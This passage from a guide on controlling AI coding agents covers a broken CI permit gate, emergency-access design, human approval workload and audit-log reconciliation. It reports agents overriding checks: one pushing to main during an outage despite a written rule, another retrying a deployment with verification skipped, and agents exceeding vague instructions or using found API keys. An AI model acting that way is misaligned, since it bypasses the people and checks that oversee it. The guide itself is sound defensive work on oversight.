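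Three further faults appeared in a 23-commit merge request meant to strengthen the gate. CI kept running its other jobs after the permit check had failed. The hook regenerated the evidence file during a push but didn't check whether that left uncommitted changes, so outdated evidence reached CI. The fix was to refuse any push with uncommitted changes, but every push created one by regenerating the file, so nobody could push.

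Then an agent followed the procedure correctly and the app still broke. A merge request for a heart animation had a valid permit and passing tests, but the change violated a rule of React, the library that draws the app's pages, in a component that wraps nearly every page. The tests checked a page while it was loading, when it still worked. Once loading finished, React crashed and left the page blank. This happened on 14 April during a concert, when the app was busy.

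The gate then delayed the repair. Reverting the change through a merge request meant waiting for the permit check and the tests. Meiklejohn didn't have ten minutes to wait, so he rolled back three deployments directly on Railway, the hosting platform. A later merge request fixed the component and added a browser test that fails on any uncaught page error.

The gate had three separate faults, and repairing one would have left the others:

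| Fault | What happened | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Running the local check was optional | Agents pushed from copies without the hook | A rule on the server that requires the check before a merge |
| The gate tested the wrong thing | A valid permit accompanied a change that blanked the app | A browser test that waits for the page to finish loading |
| There was no emergency path | The rollback would have had to wait for CI | A tested way to restore an approved version at once |

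A compulsory gate would still have accepted the heart animation, and a better browser test would not have made agents file permits. The rollback on Railway also shows that production could be changed without going through the gate. This was useful that night because Meiklejohn had the credential, but an agent with the same credential could have deployed the same way.

Meiklejohn writes that Claude made most of the fixes, in a different session each time, and that he approved them because they felt like progress. This is one developer's account of his own project, so it can't show how often such gates fail, but it does show that a team can spend weeks repairing the paperwork around a check without asking whether the check would catch a broken page.

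### Designing emergency access

Emergency access, often called "break glass" after fire alarms, is a way to bypass a check, prepared in advance for cases where following the check would do more harm than skipping it. AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* deals mainly with failures of a company's login system, but most of its advice applies more widely. A team should define what counts as an emergency and create the necessary accounts in advance, and make sure those accounts don't depend on the system that might fail. AWS's *SEC10-BP05 Pre-provision access* lists editing permissions by hand during an incident as a common mistake.

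The payment team left the bypass list for main empty, so it needs such a procedure. It could write these rules:

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who may use it? | Ines or Omar, each with a personal hardware key |
| When? | The service is down or losing data, and the normal route is too slow |
| What does it cover? | Redeploying an earlier approved release, or merging one named merge request without approval |
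| How long does it last? | One hour, after which it ends automatically |
| How is it announced? | An automatic message to both maintainers with the incident number |
| Who reviews it? | The other maintainer, within two working days |

Redeploying an approved release should be the first choice because it has already passed the checks. This would have been enough for Meiklejohn. But it isn't always safe, because the old release may not work with a database that has changed since, or may contain the flaw that the new one fixed.

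For the merge, the team can put a small application on the bypass list and allow it to bypass only through a merge request. The application can only merge the one request that a maintainer names. The log of such a narrow operation is also useful because it shows what was done. Barrett and colleagues point out that a record of someone opening an interactive session doesn't show what that person did in it.

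AWS recommends requiring a colleague's approval at any hour. This team has only two maintainers, and one may be asleep, so it lets one person act alone and relies on the announcement and the review. A larger team should require a second person. AWS also recommends logging failed attempts and sending an alert whenever someone uses emergency access outside a declared incident. Time limits vary by team, and arc42's example allows up to four hours of access.

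Emergency access can become routine if it is quicker than a merge request. Barrett and colleagues write that a team at Google might review the past week's uses at its weekly meeting. Team members know the work well enough to spot a strange request, and repeated use for the same task suggests that the normal route lacks something. The team should also practise using the access regularly, so that it finds problems such as an expired key before an emergency.

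The agent must not be able to grant or trigger this access. Otherwise the agent decides when the check applies, and the check is only advisory. In the Karakun trials, an agent with a written rule sometimes decided that a production outage justified pushing to main. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another agent that retried a deployment with an option to skip verification after it failed a preliminary check. A stranger could also write a message claiming an emergency.

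An agent may also be able to open emergency access indirectly. If an alert about a crashed service opened it automatically, an agent that could crash the service could gain access. Requiring a person to touch a hardware key prevents the agent from opening access either directly or indirectly, unless the key is plugged into the agent's machine and a program there can use it without a touch. The agent can still ask for access and prepare the fix while it waits.

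### How much can people approve?

Sending every write to a person would avoid many of these decisions, but there are too many writes. If *n* is the number of writes a day, *r* the share that goes to a person and *m* the minutes each decision takes, the work in hours a day is

*n* × *r* × *m* / 60.

| Share sent to a person | Decisions a day | Minutes each | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,000 | 2 | 67 |
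| 10% | 200 | 2 | 6.7 |
| 1% | 20 | 10 | 3.3 |

The workload in the first row would take 11 people doing nothing but reviewing, at six hours each. Sending only 1% for review leaves reviewers ten minutes for each decision.

People also seem to pay less attention as the number of requests grows. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with an agent that asked permission for its commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

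If ten of the 2,000 daily writes were dangerous, reviewers who caught them at the testers' average rate would spend 67 hours reviewing and stop one or two of them.

Anthropic ran the study on its own product and used it to justify making the classifier the default. The testers worked in a test environment, where a wrong approval did them no harm, and developers may be more careful with their own systems. The fall over a session could also be partly because the testers who saw more than 50 requests differed from the others. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of requests, but that alone doesn't prove they are careless, because most requests are probably safe.

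The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Some of those rejections must be about preference rather than danger, but they suggest that people read proposals that are rare and worth discussing. That favours asking people to approve a few whole changes rather than a steady stream of single commands.

To decide which actions need a person, the team can ask how much a mistake would cost and whether anyone could reverse it:

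| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Editing a file on a working branch | A fixed rule allows it |
| Restarting a service in staging | A fixed rule allows it, up to a daily limit |
| Changing an unfamiliar setting in staging | A model-based judge, and a person if the judge refuses repeatedly |
| Changing a table's structure in production | A person |
| Sending customer data to another company | A person, for the exact data and recipient |
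| Deleting the only backup | Nobody in normal operation |

Companies already use similar divisions. Before Anthropic released its classifier, the self-driving company Nuro built a prototype that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Claude Code lets the agent edit project files without consulting the classifier, because version control makes those edits easy to review. It calls in a person after the classifier refuses three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

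The classifier can't replace a person where mistakes would be serious. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, often because it treated a vague request as permission for a specific dangerous act. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production. Brainchurts has a different rule for code, under which the model may block a merge but only a person may approve one.

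The remaining approvals are useful only if the reviewer can refuse. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may hesitate to reject a request from a manager, and suggest having someone else audit a share of the approvals. The team can also measure its own attention, as Anthropic did, by occasionally queuing a request that is wrong but can't run.

### Finding changes that arrived without approval

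A refusal test covers only the paths that someone has listed. Comparing logs can reveal the others. The team takes every change in the resource's own log and looks for a matching approval. If *L* is the set of changes in the log and *A* the set of changes with a valid approval, the ones to investigate are

*L* ∖ *A*.

The team has to build the list from the changes made to the resource, because checking that each approval led to a change would miss any change that nobody submitted for approval.

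For a Git repository, both sides are available. GitHub's record of a push gives the actor, the time, and the commit that the branch pointed to before and after. GitHub lets a script list these records by actor, period and result. On the approval side, GitHub's *Pull request events now included in the audit log* (2021) announced that the log covers merges as well as submitted and dismissed reviews. One day's comparison for main might look like this:

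| Time | Before → after | Actor | Matching approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:12 | `a1` → `b2` | Agent | Merge request 41, approved by Omar | Matches |
| 11:40 | `b2` → `c3` | Emergency application | Incident 7, started by Ines | Goes to Omar for review |
| 14:20 | `d4` → `e5` | Agent | Merge request 43, approved by Ines | Matches, but the previous change is missing |

Each entry should begin where the last one ended. Main was at `c3` after the 11:40 entry and at `d4` before the 14:20 entry, so something moved it without being recorded in this list. Checking each entry separately would have missed that.

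Searching only for recorded bypasses is easier but finds less. Powerpipe, a tool for querying logs, has a ready-made search that lists each time someone overrode a branch's protection, with the commit and the actor. Panther's *GitHub Audit logs queries* notes that GitHub's log records a bypass but not what the person did, and provides a search for the same person's other actions around that time. Neither search would find a push by an exempt actor, but the full comparison would, because main changed without a matching approval.

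The log can also help when an agent has used a person's account. Many entries in GitHub's audit log identify the token as well as the account, so if Ines gave the agent its own token, Omar can tell its actions from hers. He should also check the log for changes to settings, such as whether GitHub's automated jobs may approve merge requests.

The agent must not be able to edit either record. AWS advises sending logs from emergency accounts to a separate account that collects logs, and the same setup suits these records. An unapproved change can go unnoticed until the next comparison, so comparing once a night may not be often enough for the payments table.

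For refunds, the team should compare the payment provider's list of payouts with the `issue_refund` log. If the provider lists 212 payouts and the log has 210 entries, two refunds probably went out by another route, perhaps through an API key that the agent found. The team should revoke the key, add the route to its inventory and include it in the next round of refusal tests.
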